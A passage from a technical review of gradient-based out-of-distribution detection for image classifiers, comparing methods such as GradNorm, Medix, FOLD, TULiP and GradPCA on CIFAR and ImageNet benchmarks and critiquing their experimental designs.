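On CIFAR-10-C, the gradient detector had an AUROC of at least 99.75% for every reported corruption, even at the mildest level, while the Mahalanobis method ranged from 89.9% to 99.9%. The traffic signs were harder. With mild noise, the gradient detector's AUROC was 50.2%, no better than chance, but it rose to 94.8% at the highest noise level. With mild haze, the gradient detector reached 95.8%, compared with 66.5% for the Mahalanobis method. With severe snow, the Mahalanobis method did better, reaching 99.98% compared with 97.66%.

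Near-perfect detection of mild corruption may not be useful, because a classifier may still label a slightly blurred image correctly. The contrast between the two collections is also odd. A detector can separate two sets of images by any consistent difference in processing or storage, and the experiment doesn't rule this out for CIFAR-10-C.

### Adversarial images

In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues applied the same label, gradient norms and small detector to adversarial images. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with six methods and trained the detector to separate the altered images from the originals. The detector's AUROC ranged from 89.6% to 98.5% across two network types. Using the classifier's confidence instead gave AUROCs of 49.7% to 60.4%, close to chance, because these attacks can produce confident wrong answers.

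The full Mahalanobis method did better on two attacks, with AUROCs of at least 99.95%, and worse on the other four, even though Lee and colleagues report its results with the best settings for each attack. The gradient norms contain information that confidence lacks here. But the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, so the experiment doesn't test whether an attacker who knew about the detector could fool it too.

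### Testing on the same source

All these results share the weakness that the detector was trained on examples from the same OOD dataset it was tested on. Lee and AlRegib pooled the gradients from an ID test set and an OOD test set, then used 40% to train the detector, 40% to validate it and 20% to test it. SVHN has 26,032 test images, so a detector for SVHN trains on about 10,400 of them, whereas using confidence requires no training on SVHN images.

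The detector therefore solves an easier problem than OOD detection. One detector learns to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN and another to tell it from LSUN, but in use nobody knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. Thousands of labelled examples from the test source also help a detector much more than tuning a few hyperparameters does, although Lee and AlRegib present the lack of tuning as an advantage over ODIN and the Mahalanobis method.

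The experiments also can't show how much of the result is due to gradients. A small network trained on the same examples might separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 using softmax probabilities, the size of each layer's activations or even average colours. The table includes no such control.

### Noise as a substitute

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* argues that a detector trained on the OOD test sets can overfit to them, and repeats the method with uniform noise as the outlier examples. The classifier is the ImageNet network used to evaluate GradNorm, and the table gives FPR95.

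| OOD images | Confidence | Detector trained on noise | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 63.69% | 75.49% | 50.03% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 79.98% | 73.82% | 46.48% |
| Scenes (Places) | 81.44% | 87.90% | 60.86% |
| Textures | 82.73% | 43.39% | 61.42% |
| Average | 76.96% | 70.15% | 54.70% |

On average, the noise-trained detector is 15.45 points worse than GradNorm, which needs no outlier examples. The detector beats confidence on average only because of the textures. Without them, its average FPR95 is 79%, compared with 75% for confidence, and its average AUROC is slightly lower, at 78.3% compared with 79.3%.

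This comparison changes the ID dataset and the network as well as the outlier examples, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to training on noise. Uniform noise is an especially poor substitute for real images. It has no edges, shapes or objects, so many rules will separate its gradients from those of photographs, and training doesn't favor the rules that also work for an unknown plant.

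Noise can reasonably stand in for static from a broken camera. It may also stand in for textures, which often have fine, repetitive detail and no central object, and this would explain the low FPR95 in the table. It can't stand in for photographs of new classes, because they share most of their features with the training images.

### A fairer design

A fair test holds out whole datasets. With five OOD datasets, this means training and tuning the detector on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each dataset has been the test set once. Datasets of the same kind should be held out together. SUN and Places both contain scenes, for example, so a detector trained on SUN has already learned from images like those in Places.

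The results should appear separately for each source. Testing on ten thousand images from one source measures performance on that source very precisely, but it still covers only one unfamiliar source. The noise-trained detector's FPR95 ranged from 43% to 88% across four sources, so replacing one of them can change the average a lot.

As with Oberdiek and colleagues' detector, a fair comparison also requires training the same small network on confidence, entropy and the feature norm, with the same outlier examples.

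### Unlabelled data from deployment

Once a classifier is in use, it receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs without labels. Training on this mixture could give a detector examples of the OOD inputs it will actually face. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, use gradients to pick out the likely OOD images:

1. Train a classifier on labelled ID images, and average its gradients over those images to get a reference.
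2. Compute the gradient for each unlabelled image, with the predicted class as the label.
3. Take the median of these gradients separately for each parameter, and measure its L2 distance from the reference.
4. For each image, calculate how much this distance would fall if that image were left out. Remove the images with the largest falls.
5. Repeat the previous two steps until no removal makes much difference.
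6. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID images from the removed ones.

The reference should be close to zero after training, so the filter in effect picks out images that shift the median gradient away from zero.

For example, suppose the reference for one parameter is 0, three familiar images have gradients of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.8 and 0.9. The median is 0.1. Leaving out either unfamiliar image lowers it to 0.05, while leaving out any familiar image raises it to at least 0.4, so the filter removes the unfamiliar images. Changing 0.9 to 900 would not change any of these medians, but it would raise the average of the five gradients from 0.34 to about 180.

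Only the filter uses gradients. The finished detector is a copy of the classifier with one extra output, so scoring a new image takes just a forward pass. Filtering about 15,000 images takes 75 to 91 minutes on an A100 GPU, but it happens only once.

Abbas and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the filter's error rates. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is OOD, the bound on the share of ID images wrongly removed includes the term $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and the bound on the share of OOD images wrongly kept includes $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$. The first term is at least 100% when $\pi \geq 1/2$, and the second when $\pi \leq 1/3$, so both bounds are informative only when between a third and a half of the mixture is OOD. Even at $\pi = 0.4$, the bounds are at least 67% and 75%. They apply to the best possible subset, which the step-by-step search may not find.

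In the main experiments, half of each mixture consists of OOD images from the dataset used for testing. Using these images is more defensible than in Lee and AlRegib's design because they are unlabelled and a real deployment would supply them. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Medix had an FPR95 of 0.16% on SVHN and averaged 5.42% over five OOD datasets. WOODS, an earlier method that uses the same kind of mixture, averaged 6.74%. But Abbas and colleagues chose the filter's settings to maximise OOD performance, which requires labels that a deployed system wouldn't have.

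Replacing the gradient filter with one that removes low-confidence images raised FPR95 on SVHN from 0.16% to 35.43%. This suggests that gradients identify outliers much better than confidence does, but the confidence filter may have been poorly set up, because Outlier Exposure reached 2.86% by treating the whole mixture as outliers, with no filter. Most of the success on SVHN therefore comes from having SVHN images in the training data.

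Another test confirms how much the source of the unlabelled outliers matters. When they were 300,000 random images from elsewhere, Medix's FPR95 on SVHN was 41.29%, well below the 68.8% to 69.8% of the three other methods that used the same images. But ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's activations and needs no outlier examples, had an FPR95 of 21.36% on SVHN in the main CIFAR-100 comparison.

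## Using a gradient norm directly as a score

GradNorm uses the size of one gradient as the score, so unlike a trained detector, it needs no examples of errors or unfamiliar inputs. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* introduced it in 2021 and reported that it detected many more OOD images on ImageNet than confidence did. A year later, Igoe and colleagues objected that the same score can be computed from the network's features and probabilities without any gradient, and that other combinations of the two sometimes work better.

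### The algorithm

1. Run the input through the trained network and keep the feature vector $h$ and the class probabilities $p$.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target, which gives every class the probability $1/C$.
3. Take the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's weights, leaving out the biases.
4. Add up the absolute values of the entries. This L1 norm is the score.
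5. Flag the input as OOD if the score is *below* a threshold.

To set the threshold, score some held-out ID inputs and pick the value that 95% of them exceed. This takes no OOD data.

For example, an input might produce the features (1, 2, 0) and the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Subtracting 1/3 from each probability gives an error signal of about (0.37, −0.13, −0.23). The absolute values of the gradient's nine entries add up to a score of 2.2. A less certain prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with the same feature norm scores 0.4. With a threshold of 1, GradNorm would accept the first input and flag the second.

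### Results on ImageNet

The main test used a ResNetv2-101 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The OOD data were 10,000 photographs of plants and animals, 10,000 scenes each from the SUN and Places collections, and 5,640 textures, all from categories that ImageNet lacks. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| ODIN | 72.99% | 82.56% |
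| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |

GradNorm's FPR95 is 16 points lower than that of energy, the next-best score, and 22 points lower than that of confidence. It beat energy on all four sets, by 12 to 19 points. The Mahalanobis method had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm on the textures (52.23% compared with 61.42%) but did very badly on the other three sets. The GradNorm paper suggests that each class's feature distribution is harder to estimate with 1,000 classes. GradNorm was the best of the five in 2021, but it still accepted more than half of the OOD images as in-distribution.

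The gain was less clear on a second network, a DenseNet-121. GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for energy and 64.47% for confidence. But its AUROC was 88.07%, less than a point above energy's 87.30%, and on the Places scenes energy had the higher AUROC. Because AUROC covers every threshold and FPR95 only one, GradNorm's advantage over energy on this network depends on where the user sets the threshold. The choice of network also matters, since energy on the DenseNet did better than GradNorm on the ResNet by both measures.

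On small images, GradNorm again had the best averages, but it did poorly on scenes from Places365. With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 28.39%, compared with 39.70% for energy and 60.53% for confidence. With CIFAR-100, the three figures were 56.10%, 70.57% and 82.72%. GradNorm accepted only 0.23% of the cropped LSUN scenes on the CIFAR-10 network and 1.12% on the CIFAR-100 network. However, it accepted 57.85% of the Places365 scenes on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 46.48% for energy. On the CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC for Places365 was 65.99%, below even the 69.05% for confidence.

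The GradNorm paper describes the method as free of hyperparameters. A user who adopts its defaults has none to set, but the paper compared layers, norms and temperatures on the same four OOD sets that it used for the main result. On ImageNet, switching from the L1 norm to L2 is enough to make GradNorm do only about as well as confidence. The L1 version also did well on the DenseNet and on CIFAR images, so its success isn't just the result of tuning on one benchmark.

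### Uniform target or predicted class?

The same paper compared the uniform target with the predicted class, using the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient for both. It reversed the sign of the predicted-class score, because a large norm with that label suggests an OOD input. On the SUN scenes, FPR95 was 48.35 points lower with the uniform target than with the predicted class.

GradNorm's FPR95 on SUN is 46.48%, so the predicted-class norm's must have been about 95%. At this threshold, the predicted-class norm was no better than a score that ignored the image, which would accept 95% of the OOD images along with 95% of the ID ones. Confidence alone had an FPR95 of 79.98%.

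The GradNorm paper attributes the difference to the uniform target, which captures information about all the classes. This can only be part of the explanation, since confidence uses just one class probability and does much better than the predicted-class norm. GradNorm's output factor, $\sum_k |1/C - p_k|$, uses all the classes, and on its own it had an FPR95 of 69.49% on SUN, about 10 points lower than confidence. Multiplying it by the feature norm lowered the FPR95 by another 23 points.

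SUN images tend to have smaller features than ImageNet images, which helps when the target is uniform and hurts when it is the predicted class. So most of the 48 points come from whether the two factors agree.

### What each factor contributes

The next table separates the two factors on the ResNet, again averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
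| Output factor alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| Product (GradNorm) | 54.70% | 86.31% |

The product has a better AUROC and FPR95 than either factor on every set. It works because the factors detect different unfamiliar images. The output factor was much better on the plants and animals, with an AUROC of 88.45% compared with 74.33% for the feature norm, but the feature norm had the lower FPR95 on SUN and on the textures. Small features can give an unfamiliar image a low score even if its prediction is confident, and an uncertain prediction can do the same even if its features are large.

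The temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax, changes how much each factor affects the score. At $T = 1/16$, nearly every prediction is close to 100% confident, so the output factor is almost constant. GradNorm's AUROC then falls to 74.74%, about what the feature norm achieves alone.

At $T = 1024$ the AUROC is 76.75%. The GradNorm paper explains this drop by noting that the output factor approaches zero. But shrinking every score in the same proportion wouldn't change the ranking. What changes is the quantity being measured. At a high temperature,

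$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{C}\Big(1 + \frac{z_k - \bar z}{T}\Big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. The output factor is then approximately $\frac{1}{CT}\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|$, which is the average spread of all 1,000 logits. The winning class contributes only one term out of 1,000, so the score says little about how far it stands out. The default of $T=1$ had the lowest average FPR95, but $T=2$ was within half a point of it and did better on both sets of scenes.

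GradNorm also got worse as the networks got larger. The paper tested five networks from the same family:

| Layers | Width | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | standard | 56.91% | 84.17% |
| 101 | standard | 55.84% | 84.63% |
| 50 | three times | 61.74% | 81.89% |
| 152 | double | 61.76% | 81.33% |
| 101 | three times | 66.20% | 78.89% |

The 101-layer network of standard width does slightly worse here than in the main result, although the architecture is the same. Width seems to matter more than depth. Going from 50 to 101 layers at standard width helped a little, while tripling the width raised FPR95 by 5 points with 50 layers and by 10 points with 101. The GradNorm paper concludes that the method suits networks of moderate size. It gives no results for confidence or energy on the wider networks, so those scores could also get worse as width increases.

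### The objection that no gradient is needed

GradNorm's score is exactly the feature norm times the output factor, and both are available after the forward pass. The GradNorm paper derived this product and presented it as a strength because it combines information from the features and the output. Igoe and colleagues argued instead that if the score is only a product of two ordinary quantities, its success is not evidence that gradients are especially useful, and other products might work just as well.

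They tested this on their six pairs of small-image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and on the ImageNet benchmark described above, with the same type of network. The table gives mean AUROCs.

| Score | Small images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| GradNorm's output factor | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| GradNorm | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Expected norm (ExGrad), last layer | 92.5% | 69.4% |
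| Feature norm × confidence | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Feature norm × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

On the small images, GradNorm's output factor did better without the feature norm in five of the six pairs. Plain confidence, the simplest baseline, scored only 0.3 points lower than the output factor alone and also beat every gradient score.

The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD set, where GradNorm reached 99.5% and its output factor 94.8%. GradNorm averaged 95.4% on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 93.8% for the output factor, but only 88% on the two networks trained on digits, where the output factor averaged 93%. This helps explain why the two papers disagree, since the GradNorm paper tested only networks trained on photographs. The feature norm can improve or worsen detection, and it is hard to know which without OOD examples.

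On ImageNet the feature norm clearly helped, but it worked better multiplied by energy than in GradNorm, with an AUROC 0.6 to 2.3 points higher on all four OOD sets. Igoe and colleagues got 91.7% with the $L_{0.3}$ norm, but that was the best of 48 combinations tried on the test data, so 87.9% is the better figure to compare with GradNorm.

The product with energy uses different information from GradNorm, so it isn't quite a simpler version of it. Energy rises when all the logits rise together, while the softmax probabilities stay the same. The product also assumes that energy is positive, since a larger feature norm would otherwise lower the score. Energy is at least $\log C$ plus the mean logit, so with 1,000 classes it can be negative only if the mean logit is below −6.9. With ten classes, the threshold is −2.3.

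### Why the expected norm failed on ImageNet

Igoe and colleagues' own score, the expected norm, was the best gradient score on the small images, but on ImageNet it was 10 points worse than confidence. They were unsure why, and suggested that the sum of variances $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ might behave differently with many more classes.

A simpler explanation is that the expected norm multiplies this sum by the feature norm, and the two conflict. On ImageNet, where the feature norm is very informative, the conflict cancels much of the signal, as it did for the predicted-class norm on the SUN scenes.

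Subtracting the sum from 1 before multiplying should resolve the conflict, but this version reached an AUROC of only 74.8%, compared with 79.9% for the adjusted sum without the feature norm. The implementation may be the cause. On each of the four OOD sets, the AUROC is within half a point of the value that the GradNorm paper reports for the feature norm alone, which would happen if the other factor hardly varied. Averaging the 1,000 variances instead of adding them would have this effect, because 1 minus the average always lies between 0.999 and 1. The low score is therefore weak evidence against combining the sum of variances with the feature norm.

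### How far the objection reaches

For last-layer scores, the objection follows from algebra alone. It applies to the gradient's direction as well as its size, and to trained detectors that use only last-layer gradients. A new score of this kind should therefore be compared with other simple functions of $h$ and $p$, not just with confidence.

This doesn't make GradNorm a bad score. On ImageNet it beat confidence by 7 points of AUROC in Igoe and colleagues' own table. Thinking about gradients also led to a product that few people would have tried otherwise. The objection is to the explanation of why it works and to the idea that the benefit requires computing a gradient.

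The algebra doesn't extend to the whole network. Earlier layers added little or nothing in either paper's tests. But those tests reduced each gradient to one norm, so they can't rule out useful information in how the gradient is distributed across the layers.

A norm also discards the gradient's direction. Two inputs can have gradients with the same norm that would change completely different parameters, and possibly only one of those changes is typical of the training data. Detecting this difference requires reference gradients from the training data, which neither GradNorm nor ExGrad uses.

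Trained detectors are a third case, because they can weight each layer separately. In the object-detection experiments, adding gradients to the output features improved detection slightly. But most trained detectors have not been compared with detectors that use activations from the same layers, so it is unclear how much of their success depends on a backward pass.

Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may contain useful information. They claim only that the existing methods hadn't extracted any that was hard to get by other means.

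### Curvature without a backward pass

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) supports their view, although its method starts from a different idea. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. The total curvature is the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. For an ImageNet network, the trace was about 27,000 on ID images, 47,000 on OOD images that are hard to detect and 61,000 on easier ones.

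These measurements are relevant to whole-network gradients. If one ignores the curvature of the logits themselves, the trace equals

$$\sum_k p_k \,\|\nabla \log p_k\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the expected squared gradient norm. So this norm does tend to be larger for OOD images. But it also rises when the prediction becomes less certain, and the averages don't show how much of the difference would remain among images with the same confidence.

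The curvature of the whole network is slow to compute, so Park and colleagues built their detector, FOLD, on the curvature with respect to the features instead. Let $w_k$ be the row of last-layer weights for class $k$. The trace is then

$$\sum_k p_k \|w_k\|_2^2 - \Big\|\sum_k p_k w_k\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

which measures how far apart the weight vectors of the likely classes are. If all the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, it reduces to $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, the output factor of the expected norm.

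Suppose two classes have a probability of 50% each. The trace is 0.1 if their weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 1 if they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With the same probabilities, the trace is therefore larger when the network confuses very different classes than when it confuses similar ones. Gradients in earlier layers can also reflect this difference, but FOLD measures it from the last layer's weights, without a backward pass.

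The weights add useful information on the larger datasets. Using the trace above instead of $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ raised the mean AUROC from 84.10% to 85.74% on ImageNet and from 86.35% to 88.65% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset. The change made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

FOLD also differs from GradNorm in dividing $h$ by $\|h\|^\alpha$ before computing the probabilities, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Removing the norm completely ($\alpha = 1$) raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.72% to 92.46% but lowered it on ImageNet-200 from 87.81% to 62.23%. The best partial setting raised the ImageNet-200 AUROC to 88.65%. Park and colleagues conclude that the feature norm carries useful information on complex datasets and mostly adds noise on simple ones. Igoe and colleagues' results differed between their two benchmarks in a similar way.

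But the collapse on ImageNet-200 may have another cause. Dividing by the full norm also shrinks the logits, which pushes every prediction towards uniform. Confidence can still rank inputs after this change, and its AUROC rose slightly, from 87.41% to 87.65%. So removing the size of the features didn't remove the information confidence uses to rank inputs. Rescaling every feature vector to the same typical length, instead of to length 1, would separate the effect of removing differences in size from the effect of shrinking the logits.

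Across four ID datasets, FOLD averaged an AUROC of 87.20%, compared with 84.35% for confidence and 85.42% for energy. When an automatic procedure chose $\alpha$ from ID data alone, the average fell to 86.24%, less than one percentage point above energy. As with the $L_{0.3}$ norm, part of the gain depends on a setting that is hard to choose without OOD data.

### Removing the features behind a high logit

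*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses a gradient to change the features instead of using its size as a score. It takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features, not the parameters. It then sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, estimates the new logits, and flags the input if their energy is low.

The assumption is that an OOD input's high logit often comes from a few features, while a familiar input's comes from many. If the predicted class has weights (2, 1, 1), an OOD input with features (3, 0, 0) and a familiar input with features (1, 2, 2) both get a logit of 6. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the OOD input's logit to 0 and the familiar input's to 4.

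In this example the gradient is the weight vector (2, 1, 1), whatever the input. The same is true whenever the method works on the feature vector that enters the last layer. The method would then remove the same features from every input with the same predicted class, so a lookup table could replace the backward pass. The method works on the penultimate layer by default, so this should apply to the convolutional networks. But the estimate of the new logits would then be exact, and the paper reports small errors, so the implementation may intervene earlier in the network.

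On CIFAR-100, the paper reports an average FPR95 of 23.15% over six OOD sets, compared with 68.45% for energy and 80.13% for confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell by only half a point. These are large gains, but several of the numbers need checking:

- The same default setting has an FPR95 of 23.15% in some of the paper's tables and 25.75% in others.
- Removing a *random* 5% of the features gave 45.32%, 23 points better than energy on the intact features. It is hard to see why such a small random change would help so much.
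- In the ImageNet results, six of the baselines have identical values for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, down to the second decimal place. Two different networks would hardly produce the same results, so at least one set must be wrong.

### GradNorm as a baseline today

Neither *Gradient Short-Circuit* nor Park and colleagues include GradNorm in their main comparisons, although both cite it. They also don't test the feature norm times energy, so their results can't show whether the newer methods improve on this product, which takes one line of code to compute. Neither provides an up-to-date result for GradNorm.

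*Gradient Short-Circuit* also credits GradNorm with detecting misclassifications, but the 2021 experiments tested it only on detecting OOD images. There is little reason to expect GradNorm to detect errors well, since it will usually accept a confident mistake on an ordinary input.

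## Comparing an input's gradient with the training data's gradients

A plain norm measures a gradient's size but not its direction. To check whether that direction is typical of the training data, a detector needs information about how much training gradients usually vary in each direction, or at least which directions they occupy.

### Fisher scaling

The *Fisher information matrix* $F$ records how much the gradients vary. It is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability for one example. Each diagonal entry is the average squared derivative for one parameter, and the other entries record how the derivatives for two parameters vary together. The Fisher-scaled squared size of a gradient is

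$$g^\top F^{-1} g .$$

Suppose a network has two parameters and $F = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, so derivatives are typically around 10 for the first parameter and around 1 for the second. The gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a norm of 3, but their Fisher-scaled squared sizes are $9/100 = 0.09$ and $9/1 = 9$. The second gradient is larger after scaling because a derivative of 3 is three times the usual size for the second parameter but unremarkable for the first.

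The off-diagonal entries also affect the scaled size. If both diagonal entries are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.9, the two derivatives usually rise and fall together. The gradient (1, 1) follows this pattern and has a scaled squared size of 1.05, while (1, −1) breaks it and has one of 20. Using only the diagonal entries gives 2 for both gradients.

### A distance and a variance

The scaled size has two interpretations. In the first, it is the squared Mahalanobis distance, here applied to gradients instead of features. If the training gradients have mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, the squared distance of a new gradient is

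$$(g-\mu)^\top C^{-1} (g-\mu) .$$

When training has converged, the gradients of all the training examples average to zero, so $\mu = 0$. The covariance is then the average of $gg^\top$, which is $F$, and the distance becomes $g^\top F^{-1} g$. The only other requirements are that the gradients exist and that $F$ has an inverse.

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025) give this derivation in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* and conclude that the score is large if and only if the input is OOD. But the algebra shows only that a large score means the gradient is unusual. A rare but legitimate training example can also have an unusual gradient, and an OOD input can have an ordinary one.

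In the second interpretation, the scaled size measures how uncertain a prediction is. As in Grünefeld and colleagues' method, an output with gradient $g$ has a variance of about $g^\top \Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the parameters. They treat all parameters as equally uncertain, which gives the plain squared norm. Classical statistics says instead that with $N$ examples, under suitable conditions, $\Sigma$ is close to $F^{-1}/N$. The variance is then

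$$\frac{1}{N}\, g^\top F^{-1} g .$$

If the training loss changes sharply when a parameter changes, the data determine that parameter precisely, and a prediction that depends on it is fairly certain. With 1,000 examples, the two gradients above correspond to standard deviations of about 0.009 and 0.095.

This result requires, among other conditions, a single best set of parameters and a model that can represent the true distribution. Neural networks usually don't meet these conditions, so Schmitt and colleagues offer two alternatives based on the Hessian $H$ of the average training loss. With $\Sigma = H^{-1}FH^{-1}/N$, the score approximates how much the prediction would vary if one removed a random training example and retrained the network. With $\Sigma = H^{-1}/N$, it describes how far the prediction would move if one added the test input to the training data with a wrong target. These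 alternatives need an invertible Hessian and bounded second derivatives, but not a single best set of parameters. As the data grow, all three versions of $\Sigma$ become the same for a well-specified model.

### Which gradient to use

The matrix $F$ is computed from gradients of the training loss, but the variance formula uses the gradient of the *output* whose uncertainty is being estimated. Schmitt and colleagues use both kinds. In regression with squared error, a training example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by the prediction error. If errors are about equally large for all inputs, both kinds of gradient vary in the same directions.

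The choice between the loss gradient and a logit's gradient matters more for a classifier. The loss gradient for the predicted class shrinks as confidence rises, while a logit's gradient is one row of $J$ and doesn't contain the error signal. Fisher scaling can't undo this shrinkage because $F$ is the same for every input, so a score based on the loss gradient will still tend to miss confident mistakes.

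Estimating $F$ from training labels can also make it depend mostly on a few hard or mislabelled examples, because a classifier that fits nearly all its training data has tiny loss gradients on most examples. Drawing labels from the model's own probabilities avoids the dependence on wrong labels, but examples the model classifies confidently still contribute little.

### Testing the variance on weather forecasts

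The full matrix is far too large to store. A network with 10 million parameters has an $F$ with 100 trillion entries, or 400 terabytes. Schmitt and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which takes one number per parameter. Adam, a widely used optimiser, already stores a running average of squared gradients for each parameter, so a minimal version of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{\nu_i + \epsilon},$$

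where $\nu_i$ is Adam's average and $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Scoring an input takes about one gradient computation.

They tested the method on a reduced version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the global weather six hours ahead. Feeding each forecast back into the network gives forecasts for later days. They trained it on weather from 1979 to 2013, tuned the uncertainty estimates on 2014 to 2017, and tested on 2018 to 2021. The outputs they studied included rainfall, peak temperature and the cube of wind speed, which determines the power of a wind turbine. Across two network architectures, they tested 252 quantities, each with about 6,000 forecasts.

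Schmitt and colleagues compared the gradient method with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and with Monte Carlo dropout using ten runs. They measured how well each uncertainty estimate correlated with the forecast error, how fast the average error fell when they removed the most uncertain forecasts, and how well the estimate predicted the spread of the observations. Ensembles were best on average, but the gradient method gave similar results with the least computation. It improved when they learned a separate scaling factor for each block of parameters.

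This is good evidence that the score can find forecasts with large errors. The test used ordinary weather from later years, so it provides little evidence about OOD detection. It is also unclear how much Fisher scaling contributes, because $\epsilon$ was chosen from values between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{9}$, and at the upper end the formula is practically the plain squared norm. Separate results for the plain norm would show how much the scaling adds.

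### Using the trained weights as a reference

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, ask what would happen if someone disturbed a network before the end of its training and then finished training it. Under a linear approximation of training, they show that the change in the final output for a test input is at most a constant plus a multiple of

$$\min_x \|\nabla f(z) - \nabla f(x)\| ,$$

where $z$ is the test input, $x$ ranges over the training examples and $f$ gives the logits. The bound is small if some training example has nearly the same logit gradients as the test input.

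Finding the nearest gradient would require the training data, so they derive a looser bound that doesn't. Training moves the weights along combinations of the training examples' gradients. The total movement therefore contains some information about those gradients, and a test gradient that aligns with it is probably more familiar. The method, TULiP, uses this as follows:

1. Add random noise to the weights ten times, and average the squared changes in the logits. This estimates the squared size of the logits' gradients without backpropagation.
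2. Move the weights 4% further from their starting values and measure the change in the logits. This estimates the alignment. The true starting values are usually unknown, so TULiP substitutes their expected values, which are zero for most weights.
3. Add the squared size to a typical value for ID inputs, and subtract a multiple of the alignment.
4. Rescale the spread of the ten noisy predictions to match the result, average their softmax probabilities, and use the entropy of the average as the score.

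The method needs about a dozen forward passes per input. It stores a few constants fitted on held-out in-distribution data, but no training gradients. Its noise is equally large for every weight, so it doesn't use Fisher scaling.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides OOD images into *near* sets, which resemble the training data, and *far* sets. Each table cell gives the AUROC for near images, then for far images. The Mahalanobis method and ViM both compare an input's features with those of the training data. ViM measures the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

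| ID dataset | Confidence | Entropy | Mahalanobis | ViM | TULiP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7% | 88.1 / 90.8% | 84.2 / 89.7% | 88.7 / 93.5% | 89.4 / 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8% | 80.6 / 78.1% | 58.7 / 69.4% | 75.0 / 81.7% | 80.8 / 78.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1% | 83.6 / 90.5% | 61.9 / 74.7% | 78.7 / 91.3% | 83.8 / 91.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.0 / 85.2% | 76.6 / 86.2% | 55.4 / 74.3% | 72.1 / 92.7% | 78.4 / 88.9% |

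TULiP outputs an entropy, so entropy is the right baseline. TULiP improves on it by 0.2 to 1.8 points on near images and by 0.5 to 2.6 points on far ones. ViM does better than TULiP on far images in every row and worse on near ones. Zhang and colleagues say that TULiP ranks first or second on near images for all four datasets, but three scores that use only the classifier's output beat it on CIFAR-100, and the best of them reaches 81.3%.

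In a further experiment on ImageNet, the size of the gradient contributed little to detection. Without the alignment term, step 3 gives the squared norm of the logit gradients plus a constant, and this score was only slightly larger for OOD images than for in-distribution images. Including the alignment term improved the AUROC on far OOD images by more than 15%.

Some of this may come from the logits themselves rather than from the alignment term. For example, a two-layer network with output $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, where $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, has an output of 6 and a gradient of (3, 2). If both weights started at zero, the dot product of the gradient and the total weight movement is $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, twice the output. In any plain ReLU network without biases or normalisation, this product equals the output times the number of layers, so it adds no information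 beyond the logits. The ResNets in the experiment have normalisation and skip connections, so the relation doesn't hold exactly for them. Replacing the alignment term with the size of the logits would be a simple check.

### Principal components of the training gradients

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses only the gradient's direction. It builds on the observation that inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients in well-trained classifiers. With $C$ classes, the training gradients should then lie close to a subspace with at most $C$ dimensions, although each gradient may have millions of entries. An input is suspicious if its gradient points out of this subspace.

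A classifier has $C$ outputs, so the method first adds up the logits to get a single number to differentiate. It then takes these steps:

1. Average the gradients of the training examples in each class, and subtract the overall mean from each of these averages.
2. Find the principal components of the centred averages, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation they capture. Keep enough of them to capture 99%.
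3. For a new input, compute the gradient and subtract the same overall mean.
4. Project the result onto the components and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole vector.
5. Flag the input if this ratio falls below a threshold.

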